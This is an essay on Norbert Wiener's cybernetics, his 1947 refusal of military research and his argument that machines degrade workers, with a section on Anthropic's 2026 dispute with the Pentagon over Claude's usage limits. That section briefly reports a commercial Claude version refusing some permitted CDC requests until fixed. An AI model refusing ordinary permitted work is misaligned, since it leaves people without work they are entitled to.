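# Human direction of automated systems and the loss of human purpose, from Norbert Wiener to meaningful human control

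## Cybernetics and its idea of purpose

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. From the late 1940s he also warned about the effects of automatic machines on the people who lived and worked with them. He argued that machines could degrade people by employing them below their capacities, and that the gravest danger lay in who directed the machines and for what ends. Engineers, philosophers and diplomats have since returned to these questions, lately under the name of meaningful human control, which requires people to keep enough control over an automated system to direct it and answer for what it does.

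Wiener took his Harvard doctorate at nineteen and taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. He set out cybernetics in *Cybernetics* (1948) and rewrote it for readers who lacked the mathematics in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian of science who introduced a 1989 reprint of the second book, writes that Wiener guarded his independence closely. Wiener resigned from the National Academy of Sciences, avoided money that might compromise him and refused military work after the Second World War. Heims reports that most of Wiener's scientific colleagues admired the mathematics and thought the rest eccentric.

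### From anti-aircraft guns to feedback

Cybernetics began with a gunnery problem. By 1940 aircraft flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of an anti-aircraft shell, so a gunner had to aim at the place where shell and plane would arrive together. The simplest way to predict that place is to extend the plane's present course in a straight line, which works until the first shell bursts and the pilot begins to zigzag. Wiener pointed out that evasion has limits. Too sharp a turn makes the pilot black out and may break up the plane. Moving the controls changes the plane's acceleration first, then its velocity, and only then its position. A pilot under fire also tends to fall back on the manoeuvres he learned in training. A plane's past flight path therefore provides some statistical information about its future path.

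Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow treated predicting a plane's position as a minimization problem. Let f(t) be the plane's position at time t, along one axis. A predictor can use only past readings, so it forecasts the position h seconds ahead as a weighted sum of them, ∫₀^∞ a(τ) f(t − τ) dτ, where a(τ) is the weight on the reading from τ seconds ago. If the statistics of such flights are available, a mathematician can find the weights that minimize the average squared difference between this forecast and the true position f(t + h). But the better the apparatus followed a smooth curve, the more easily small irregularities made it oscillate.

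The anti-aircraft predictor had little success as a weapon. Wiener conceded that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for curved flight, though the government found other uses for the method, and Pickering says in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success. A human gun-pointer usually worked between the instruments and the gun, and a pilot flew the target, so the mathematics had to describe both people as well as the hardware. The project's lasting result was Wiener and Bigelow's conclusion that voluntary action depends heavily on what control engineers call feedback.

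Feedback is the use of information about the result of an action to correct the next action. An elevator door should open because the elevator has arrived, not because somebody called it, or a passenger may step into an empty shaft. James Watt's governor for the steam engine also uses feedback. Two balls hang from pendulum rods on opposite sides of a rotating shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing upward and a linkage closes the intake valves; when it slows, the balls fall and the valves open. Engineers call this feedback negative because the correction opposes what the engine is doing.

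Wiener's other favourite example was the steering engine of a ship. The helmsman's wheel opens the valves of a steam engine, the engine moves the tiller, and the tiller's movement shuts the valves as it approaches the angle of the wheel. If friction holds the tiller back, the valves stay open and the steam pushes harder, so the helmsman does not need to know how stiff the rudder is.

*Cybernetics* explains why with a little algebra. Suppose the engine multiplies whatever enters it by A, and the loop subtracts λ times the output from the command X. The output is then X · A/(1 + λA). When λA is large, this is close to X/λ, whatever the value of A. With λA = 9, for instance, a ten per cent loss of engine power reduces the output by only about one per cent. The formula also shows how such systems fail. Delay in the loop can turn a correction into a push in the wrong direction, and if λA reaches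 −1, the denominator becomes zero. The rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further the other way, and the mechanism swings wildly, which Wiener called hunting.

Wiener and Bigelow asked the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether human beings ever failed like this, and he answered at once that they did. Some patients with an injured cerebellum can sit quietly, but when they reach for a cigarette, the hand swings past it, then back past it again, and never grasps it. Physicians call the condition purpose tremor. Wiener took this as significant confirmation, though a resemblance between symptoms is weaker evidence than a measured prediction. He and Rosenblueth later attempted such a prediction with cats. They loaded a thigh muscle until a tap set it twitching rhythmically, and calculated the rate from the engineers' theory of hunting. The theory gave about 13.9 twitches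 a second; the muscles mostly twitched 12 to 17 times a second, with extremes of 7 and 30. Wiener called this agreement excellent, which is generous given the spread, and he was still waiting for further experiments when he reported it.

In 1947 the group named the field "cybernetics", from the Greek word for steersman, which is also the distant origin of the word "governor".

### The 1943 account of purpose

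Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow set out a philosophical account of purpose in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), before cybernetics had its name. They proposed to study any object by its inputs and outputs, leaving aside its internal structure. They defined an object's behavior as purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event.

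In their examples, a clock is not purposeful, although somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement approaches no final condition. A gun is not purposeful either, because anyone can fire it at random. A torpedo that steers itself to its target is purposeful, because reaching the target is part of how it works. People are purposeful too. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses the drink, and the sequence of muscle contractions follows automatically.

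They then asked whether signals from the goal continue to guide a movement after it starts. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim by sight, while the torpedo corrects its course all the way to the target. They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems inconsistent with the snake example. They kept the old word "teleological" for behaviour under continuing correction. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the philosopher Christian Wolff coined "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things. Scientists had come to distrust the idea because it seemed to make a future end the cause of a present movement. But in a torpedo, the present gap between heading and target moves the rudder. Machines can therefore have purposes, in this sense, and remain wholly deterministic.

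Pickering writes that the paper erased the difference between machines, animals and humans. This is true of its classification of behaviour, and it was deliberate. Rosenblueth and colleagues had found no qualitative difference between organisms and machines "so far". They acknowledged deep differences in internal structure, but meant differences in materials and energy, such as proteins in organisms and metals in machines.

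The main objection is that the definition leaves out the difference between a goal built into a device and a reason the device has. A thermostat set to 20 degrees will hold a room at 20, and if someone carelessly turns the dial to 35, it will hold the room at 35 just as accurately. The householder who chose 20 may have had a reason, such as a sleeping infant, and could change her mind if the reason no longer applied. The thermostat has no reason for its setting and cannot reconsider it. Heims makes a related complaint about cybernetics as a whole, that it belittles subjective experience and encourages people to think of human beings as in effect machines.

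Wiener could have drawn on two ideas to answer this objection. In the 1954 edition of his popular book, he described a higher order of feedback, in which past experience changes a machine's whole policy of behaviour as well as its individual movements. He also admired the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who argued that a haphazardly built machine will leave its unstable patterns and stay longer in its stable ones, so it comes to look purposeful although nobody gave it a purpose. If Ashby was right, goals do not have to be built in. But a slightly changed objection still holds, since a pattern that lasts because it is stable is not an end that the machine can weigh against other ends and give up for a reason.

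Wiener thought words like "life", "purpose" and "soul" too loose for exact science, and he denied that the likeness between organisms and machines extended to their specific physical, chemical and spiritual processes. The 1943 definition of purpose is best read as a discovery about control, expressed with a word from ethics. In cybernetics, a purpose is the goal toward which a feedback system corrects itself, whereas in ethics it is an end that a person has reason to pursue. A machine can therefore serve its own goal perfectly while preventing people from achieving the ends they have reason to pursue.

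### Two editions of one book

Quotations from *The Human Use of Human Beings* often come from two rather different versions of the book. In the 1950 edition, Wiener wanted to explain what machines could now do in fields that had seemed purely human, and to warn against the selfish exploitation of these powers. He called the book a protest against "this inhuman use of human beings". In its last pages, he attacks American business, the FBI, teachers' loyalty oaths and congressional committees by name.

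The 1954 edition, which the 1989 reprint reproduces, is organized around an idea from physics. Its stated theme is how the statistical view of nature, which Wiener credited to the American physicist Willard Gibbs, affects modern life. The 1954 text is tidier than the earlier edition and adds later work such as Ashby's. It drops most of the earlier edition's closing attack on American institutions, along with long passages on resource exhaustion and the hazards of synthetic food.

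Wiener said he revised the book to bring it up to date and remove defects. Heims suspects that the politics of 1954 influenced the changes. That year the government stripped the physicist Robert Oppenheimer of his standing as a trusted adviser, and a publisher might well have preferred a safer subject. Heims infers this without citing any letter or instruction, and he adds that Wiener was busy with other projects and must have agreed to the changes. Either way, the year of a quotation matters, because the social criticism is bluntest in the 1950 edition and the argument from entropy is most prominent in the 1954 edition.

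### Order, variety and three claims

Entropy is a measure of disorder. It tends to increase in a closed system because disordered arrangements are far more probable than ordered ones. Living things resist this increase for a while by drawing energy and information from outside, and Wiener thought that machines with feedback did the same in a cruder way. He described both as enclaves, where order is local and temporary and has to be maintained.

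In information theory, variety matters because a less probable message tells its recipient more. The amount of information is the negative logarithm of the message's probability, so a message that was certain to arrive carries none. Wiener's example was that clichés are less illuminating than great poems. He applied the idea to society in the 1954 edition, where he wrote that machines could dominate only a society in the last stages of increasing entropy, in which the statistical differences among individuals had disappeared.

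Resisting entropy is a weaker foundation for ethics than it sounds. A prison is orderly too, and the second law of thermodynamics gives no reason to value a university above it. Wiener partly conceded this when he wrote that people may frame their values so as to treat the brief accident of human life as all-important, since those values come from people and not from physics. Heims adds that later work by the chemist Ilya Prigogine found order arising spontaneously in systems far from equilibrium, which makes Wiener's picture of a heroic struggle against chaos look exaggerated. Wiener's ethics depends only on the modest physical claim that variety among people, and the channels through which they answer back, will not last without maintenance.

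Wiener's social writing rests on three claims, each of which could be true without the others. One is that machines can degrade people. In 1950 he objected to organisations in which all orders come from above and nobody uses what the people at the bottom could report. Repetitive factory work was one of his examples of degradation. His objection would hold even if the factory's owner were kind and its product useful.

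Another claim is that who directs the machines matters most. Directing an automated system means deciding what it is for and having the power to change or stop it. In the 1954 edition, Wiener feared that a person or a group would use machines to tighten their hold on everyone else. He did not fear that machines would seize control for themselves, since those of his day were far too crude. An automatic factory with nobody on its floor degrades no one there, but the question of who commands it remains. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener asserted, without arguing for it, that power always gathers in the hands of the most unscrupulous. A reader who thinks that laws and elections can restrain the powerful can agree that it matters who directs the machines and still reject his gloomy forecast.

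Wiener's remaining claim is that technical knowledge cannot by itself determine which ends to pursue. He contrasted know-how with what he called know-what, which settles "not only how to accomplish our purposes, but what our purposes are to be". He told of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano but within a week or two proved to have no particular interest in the music. A control loop measures error against a setting, so a better loop will reach a foolish setting sooner. Technical knowledge can still inform the choice of an end by showing what we would have to give up for it and whether anyone could achieve it, and Wiener himself wanted scientists to study human nature and its built-in purposes. But he held that such knowledge still leaves a judgment to make. Even a public body with full democratic control of its machines could make that judgment badly.

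## Wiener's refusal to share missile research, 1947

In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published a letter by Wiener under the title "A Scientist Rebels". A research scientist at a large aircraft company had told him about a guided missile project and asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written during the war for the National Defense Research Committee, a government body that organized weapons research. The paper was out of print, and Wiener refused to supply it. He noted that the government owned the paper and could release it if it wished, and he used the rest of the letter to explain why he personally would not help.

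The magazine's editor called Wiener's indignation typical of many American scientists. Albert Einstein thought Wiener's attitude to the military was exemplary. But according to Heims, Wiener's open refusal to do military work was what most offended or embarrassed the colleagues who thought him eccentric.

### The argument of the letter

Scholars customarily gave scientific information to anyone who seriously asked for it. Wiener argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki nobody could follow this custom without thinking, because supplying information was "not a necessarily innocent act" and might have the gravest consequences.

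He then considered who gains the power that the information creates. He wrote that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited powers in the hands of the people they were least inclined to trust. Adamson, in *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, quotes a slightly different wording, in which the scientist ends "with the responsibility for" having done this. Those words, which hold the scientist responsible, do not appear in the 1989 reprint.

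Wiener also held that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, at least in the civilization of his day. In 1954 he added that in the long run there is no distinction between arming ourselves and arming our enemies. Adamson's explanation is that much of the cost of a new weapon goes into finding out whether it can work, and once the weapon exists, the enemy knows that it can. "Practically certain" was too strong, because several countries have built nuclear weapons since 1945 and none has used one in war. But Wiener's argument holds if there is only a serious chance of use, and missiles have been used in war many times.

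Wiener concluded that a scientist who does not want to take part in bombing defenceless people has to choose whom to inform. But he opposed continuing the military's wartime secrecy, which had restricted what scientists could tell each other, even on the same project. He thought that keeping these restrictions in peacetime would make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science. He admitted that censoring his own ideas might sound arbitrary, but he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate".

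The letter is weakest on missiles, which Wiener claimed could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would give no protection to civilians at home. But a guided missile that shoots down a bomber protects the people underneath it, and Wiener's own war work was on anti-aircraft fire. His rule was also hard to apply. He wrote that he did not expect to publish anything that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", but in 1949 he published a book on the extrapolation of time series, the kind of mathematics he had used to predict the paths of aircraft. The same equations have many peaceful uses, but publishing them for those uses also makes them available to militaries.

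### Three objections

The English mathematician G. H. Hardy, one of Wiener's mentors, would have denied that a real mathematician faces this choice. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), he called mathematics a "harmless and innocent occupation" and wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity. But as Heims notes, physicists were already experimenting with the conversion of matter into energy, which relativity allows, in the hope of building a bomb. Wiener called Hardy's attitude "pure escapism". He pointed out that electrical engineers used number theory, and argued that an effective mathematician changes society even if his motives are innocent.

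This reply does not refute a more careful version of Hardy's view. We usually blame people only for harm they could have foreseen, and someone who proves a theorem about prime numbers can rarely foresee who will use it. Wiener wanted scientists and engineers to practise an "imaginative forward glance", estimating the effects of an innovation before they made it known. This is reasonable advice for a missile designer but not much help to a number theorist. Wiener could not use Hardy's defence in 1947, however, because the man who wanted the paper had told him what it was for.

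Wiener conceded that the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so he could only protest "pro forma". He was still glad that the paper was hard to find, because this gave him an opportunity to raise the moral issue, and he sent the letter to other scientists so that they could make their own decisions. A hundred such refusals might leave a project short of competent people, but there is little evidence that Wiener had this effect. Heims mentions scientists and engineers who later refused to work on the Reagan administration's plans for nuclear war and missile defence, but he names no programme that they stopped.

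Wiener could have given another answer, which his talk of not wishing to "participate" suggests. If it is wrong to help, the existence of a willing substitute does not make it right. A locksmith who opens a house for a burglar cannot excuse himself by pointing to another locksmith who would have done it. This reasoning shows a scientist how to keep out of a wrong, but offers little guidance on how to reduce it. Refusing might even make the result worse if the substitute is less careful, a possibility Wiener does not consider in the letter.

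A defender of elected government would object that missile policy belongs to officials whom voters can remove. Nobody elected Wiener, and his mistake about what missiles could do shows the danger of leaving such judgments to one man. Wiener's direct answer was that the government, by bombing two Japanese cities, had forced scientists to reconsider. This explains his distrust but doesn't give him any authority. A better defence is that he did not hide the paper or dispute the government's right to release it. A democracy can decide to build missiles without being entitled to every mathematician's labour in peacetime.

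The objection from replaceability and the objection from democracy are in tension. A scientist's refusal comes close to a veto if he is the only person who can do the work, but if others can easily do it, his refusal achieves little and hardly interferes with the government's decision. Wiener's refusal posed no threat to democratic government largely because it was so easy to get around.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense, 2026

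In 2026 a much larger supplier, the AI company Anthropic, refused the American military. Anthropic makes Claude, a language model that generates text and can carry out tasks for users. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts of the company's quarrel with the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War.

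Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which means using weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats are still negotiating over such weapons. In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

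On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said he had many other vendors, none of whom would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei replied publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" accept.

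On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated it under two statutes.

The government's best argument is that Congress, the courts and an elected president decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and a supplier that adds its own prohibitions substitutes its judgment for theirs. This argument does not depend on whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they call on it, and a company that trains a model to refuse some tasks could train the next model to refuse more. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told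 the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

Anthropic's best argument is that a maker should say what its product cannot safely do. Amodei wrote to Michael that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued instead that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. He accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

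Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Unrebutted evidence showed that the company could not alter or shut down a model after delivery, or see what the military typed into it. She also read the "real time" remark as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

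On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case. But they rejected Anthropic's claim that this designation violated its free speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals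 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts seem to describe different products, one with limits in its contract and one with limits in its training. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic could not technically enforce the contract after delivery, while training can make a model refuse requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem, so the department had some reason to worry about future models. But the department also tests each new model before use, and Judge Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why such tests would not be enough.

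By 20 November neither side had won outright. The department may continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government would probably appeal the California decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the other case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive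 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant one because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a very small sample for a forecast.

Michael has not softened his position. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. These prohibitions are broader than the two the California order describes as the final sticking points.

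### Where the comparison with 1947 fails

Anthropic proved replaceable, much as Wiener had conceded he would be. Its rival OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude is hard to reconcile with his claim that he had plenty of other vendors. Anthropic had a veto only if Claude was hard to replace, and in that case the democratic objection has more force against Anthropic than it ever had against Wiener. Even then, the objection supports the department's right to buy elsewhere much better than it supports banning contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

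Unlike Wiener, who did not want to contribute to the missile project, Anthropic wanted to keep its military customer. Amodei raised no general objection to military work, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that American forces used the company's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Amodei also argued against autonomous weapons partly on grounds of reliability, an objection that better models could answer. Wiener objected to the weapon's purpose and to the character of the people who would control it, so a more accurate missile would not have satisfied him.

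Wiener and Anthropic also withheld different things. Wiener withheld a finished paper, and an author has no further say once an engineer has a copy. Anthropic trains and supplies a succession of models, so the military would depend on its cooperation for as long as it wanted newer versions. The Pentagon was worried about that continuing dependence, which Wiener's letter did not create.

Finally, Wiener refused as an individual professor, while Anthropic is a large company. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its refusal had far more practical effect than his, and it says the penalty it faced cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But a company of that size also holds some of the power over machines that Wiener feared. In 1950 he criticized "our military men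 and our great merchant princes" in the same sentence. His argument for an individual's right to refuse does not show that a corporation should set the limits on how a government uses its machines.

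## The repetitive factory job and the argument from degradation

Wiener refused to help the aircraft company because of what it meant to build. His complaint about factories concerned the people who worked in them, whatever the factory made. In the 1950 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he wrote that it degrades a man to chain him to an oar and use him as a source of power. He thought it almost as degrading to give a man a purely repetitive factory task, which he reckoned used less than a millionth of the man's brain. The figure is rhetorical, since nobody could have measured this in 1950. He made the same complaint about organisations run entirely from above, an ideal he attributed to "many Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government".

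### The comparison with ants

In the 1954 edition, Wiener compared human beings with ants at length and looked to the ant's body to explain why its society can run on fixed roles. An insect grows up inside a hard casing, which Wiener called a strait jacket, and then undergoes a metamorphosis so thorough that the adult can remember very little of its youth. It breathes by diffusion of air through narrow tubes. Diffusion time increases with the square of the distance, so insects stay small, and a small body has no room for a large nervous system. An adult ant has to behave almost perfectly from the start, following instructions built into its body. Wiener likened it to a computing machine with all its instructions on tape and next to no feedback.

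People develop slowly, even relative to their lifespan. A mouse that lives three years starts breeding at three months, a twelfth of the way through its life, while a human reaches puberty about a fifth of the way through. Wiener estimated that someone who studied until the age of thirty might spend forty per cent of a normal life learning. He concluded that learning is the natural foundation of a human society, just as inherited behaviour is of an ant society.

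Some of the entomology has aged badly. Desert ants learn the landmarks along their routes and use them to correct their course, which is more feedback than Wiener allowed. But his argument needs only the human half of the comparison. In numbered steps, it runs as follows:

1. Human beings can learn for a large part of their lives, and they can live in many different ways.
2. These capacities for learning and variety are what is most valuable in a human being.
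3. Using a person in a way that demands less than these capacities, or credits the person with less, is therefore a degradation and a waste.
4. The galley, the purely repetitive factory job and the organisation run entirely from above all use people in this way.
5. So all of them degrade people and waste their abilities.

Wiener argued at length that people can learn. He mostly assumed that learning and variety are what matter most about them, and this assumption is the easiest to attack.

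Wiener's charges of degradation and waste are separate, since degradation is a wrong to the person and waste is a loss to the whole community. He warned that a society of fixed functions would move "at much less than half-steam" and have fewer ways to adapt to the future, so it would probably not last as long. This warning assumes that society has a better use for the abilities it leaves idle. If machines one day did every job better than any person, society would lose nothing by leaving human talent idle, and only his charge of degradation would remain.

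His definition of degradation also covers two failings that can occur separately. A job may demand too little of a person, or an organisation may treat her as less than she is. A galley slave suffers both. A statistician may have very demanding work but an employer who never tells her what it is for or asks what she thinks of it. Wiener could object to her treatment even though her job is not repetitive, because her organisation has no way for people lower down to correct those above them.

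Wiener objected to a life in which someone is "condemned and restricted to perform the same functions over and over again", not to all dull work. His objection does not cover a student who packs boxes for a summer, because the student is neither condemned nor restricted to the job. How long people must stay in a job, and whether they can leave it or learn another, matters as much as the work itself.

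### How machines relieve degradation and how they cause it

On Wiener's argument, replacing the man at the oar with a steam engine is plainly a gain, if we set aside how he will then earn a living. Wiener expected automatic machinery to end the demand for purely repetitive factory labour. He considered such work very dull and thought its disappearance might in the long run give people the leisure they needed for their full cultural development, but he also thought the results might be as trivial as most of what radio and the cinema had offered so far. He had been just as unsure in *Cybernetics*, where he said only that it "may very well be a good thing" for machines to take over such labour. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints the passage.

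Machines can also create the kind of job Wiener objected to. Heims points to the historian David Noble, who showed in *Forces of Production* (1984) how automation deprived American machinists of their skills. In the late 1940s engineers had two ways to automate a machine tool, and they left very different jobs for the people who ran it. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements, which it then repeated. With numerical control, a programmer in an office wrote the instructions from a drawing, and the operator might do little more than load metal and watch. Industry chose numerical control, and Noble argued that managers preferred it largely because it moved decisions off the shop floor. The choice also had technical reasons, since numerical control could cut complicated aircraft parts that no machinist could easily have shaped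 by hand.

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith, proposed a general explanation for cases like this. As *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) summarizes his theory, employers break a complex craft into narrow, repetitive operations because workers who perform only one of them need less training and cost less. Managers keep the planning and design for themselves, which Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. His theory fills a gap in Wiener, who explained why repetitive work is bad for people but said less about why a sensible employer would organize it. Critics replied that Braverman made workers look passive and paid too little attention to their resistance. This complaint is fair, and it also affects his prediction, since workers who resist can sometimes keep part of the planning for themselves.

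When an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", Wiener wrote, "it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood". So even an office equipped only with pens and paper can degrade its clerks. A new machine may also relieve one worker and degrade another, so we have to look at the jobs that remain after it arrives.

### Bynum's reconstruction of Wiener's principles

Wiener never wrote out a full ethical theory. The philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, assembles one from passages in the 1954 edition. On his reading, the purpose of a human life is to flourish by learning, reasoning, creating and adapting. Bynum finds this strikingly close to Aristotle, although he knows of no evidence that Wiener consciously drew on him. A just society then has to protect the conditions in which people can flourish, and Bynum finds four principles for doing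 so, which he named himself:

- Freedom: each person should be free to develop "the full measure of the human possibilities embodied in him".
- Equality: what is just between two people must remain just if they change places.
- Benevolence: good will between people should have no limits "short of those of humanity itself".
- Minimum infringement of freedom: a community or state may need some compulsion, but it should cause "no unnecessary infringement of freedom".

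Wiener interpreted the French revolutionary motto, liberty, equality, fraternity, as the principles of freedom, equality and benevolence. We can use them to turn his complaint about factories into questions about a particular workplace. Under the principle of equality, for example, we can ask whether the manager who designed an assembly line would still think it fair if he had to work on it. The principle of minimum infringement limits what reformers may do, because a government that closed every dull workshop and ordered the workers into more improving jobs would be treating them much as their employers had.

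Bynum thinks that equality follows from Wiener's view of human nature, because the purpose of life is the same for everyone. But a slaveholder could admit that his slave shares his purpose in life and still not care whether the slave achieves it. Equality needs the further claim that each person's flourishing counts as much as anyone else's. Bynum admits that Wiener was often casual and incomplete where a reader wants rigour. Wiener stated his principles in a chapter on law, about fifty pages after his discussion of ants, and Bynum largely supplied the connection between the two. This separation may be an advantage for Wiener, since someone who finds the biology unconvincing can still accept the principles.

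### Does the argument turn a biological fact into a value?

Philosophers since David Hume have doubted that we can work out how we ought to live from facts alone. Wiener's comparison with ants seems to depend on doing so. The human body equips us to learn, but it also equips us to deceive, and nobody thinks a job is degrading because it leaves a worker's ability to deceive unused. The body also equips us for routine. We easily turn repeated actions into habits, and a factory owner might argue that this makes us naturally suited to the assembly line.

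Wiener's argument still holds if we rely on biology to prove less. Most people want to use and extend their abilities, suffer when they cannot, and have good reason to want this. This is already a claim about value, which we have to defend by thinking about human lives. We can then use biology to learn how widely people share these abilities and what will frustrate them. Similarly, knowing how lungs work helps us explain what a smoke-filled room does to people, but not prove that suffocation is bad.

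### Does it rank people by ability?

If degradation means demanding less of people than they can do, a gifted physicist in a packing plant seems to suffer a greater wrong than the less gifted man beside her, and someone with a severe cognitive disability might seem to suffer no wrong at all. Wiener sometimes wrote in ways that encourage this reading. He compared the ant to a paper pie plate, a cheap article without individual value, as though a creature's worth depended on how much it could learn. In *Cybernetics* he wrote that once machines took over routine judgment, people of mediocre attainments or less would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. He was making a prediction about the market, but a reader could easily think he was judging those people's worth.

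Bynum says that people differ in talent and potential, so a farmer or tradesman can live a good life as well as a scholar can. This helps a little, but it still grades people by their potential. A better answer uses the other half of Wiener's definition, about what an organisation credits people with. Everyone can have an equal claim to be heard and to grow, even though different people grow through different work. A man with a learning disability who could run a market stall is clearly degraded if his carers give him nothing to do except fold napkins. We can see this by comparing what he does all day with what he could do, without comparing him with anyone else.

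### The contented worker

Henry Ford, who knew more about assembly lines than Wiener did, wrote in *My Life and Work* (1922) that the idea of doing the same thing day after day terrified him but did not terrify most people. He claimed that the average worker wanted a job in which he did not have to think. Ford had an obvious interest in believing this, but some people do like repetitive jobs, and it seems presumptuous to tell them that they are victims.

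*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a review of how roboticists choose which jobs to automate, gives this objection some support. Social scientists who study drudgery, meaning repetitive work with little autonomy, find that outsiders often call a job dull when the people who do it see value and meaning in it. Calling the job dull leaves out "layers of significance" that the worker can see. In defense of Braverman, the introduction to a later edition of his book criticizes the opposite mistake, made by researchers who assume that they can discover the essence of working life simply from workers' answers to questionnaires.

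Both warnings can be right, because people are content for different reasons. A weaver may find skill in her work that a visitor cannot see, in which case the visitor was wrong to call the job repetitive. A night porter may like his job because it leaves his mind free to compose music. His employer demands little of him, but he is using his capacities, and he chose the job partly so that he could. Wiener's argument gives little reason to pity either of them. It applies more strongly to a contented worker who has never had a chance to do anything else and has stopped expecting one. Her satisfaction is real, and under the principle of minimum infringement nobody may force her out of the job. But her satisfaction doesn't show that the job is good for her, particularly if the job has changed what she expects of life.

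### Hayles on the self that Wiener defended

The literary scholar Katherine Hayles (1999), in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, thinks Wiener undermined the idea of the person he wanted to protect. Wiener valued what she calls the liberal humanist self, a coherent and rational individual with a right to autonomy. Cybernetics describes people and devices alike as parts of systems through which information flows. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson used to ask his students whether a blind man's cane is part of the man. Most of them thought a person ends at the skin. In cybernetic terms, the cane and the man form one system because the cane brings him information he needs to walk. If a person's boundary can move like this, Hayles argues, we can no longer take for granted the separate, self-governing individual to whom Wiener appealed.

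The cane also suggests an answer. A blind man with a cane and a woman on an assembly line are each joined to a device in a single loop. The man uses the cane to get where he has decided to go, while the line brings the woman her next task and sets her pace, for a purpose somebody else chose. The cases differ in whose ends the whole loop serves and who can change it. Wiener's argument therefore requires a person with ends of her own, but that person may include things outside her body. Hayles is right that cybernetics alone could not supply an account of such a person, since a purpose in the cybernetic sense need not be anyone's reason for acting.

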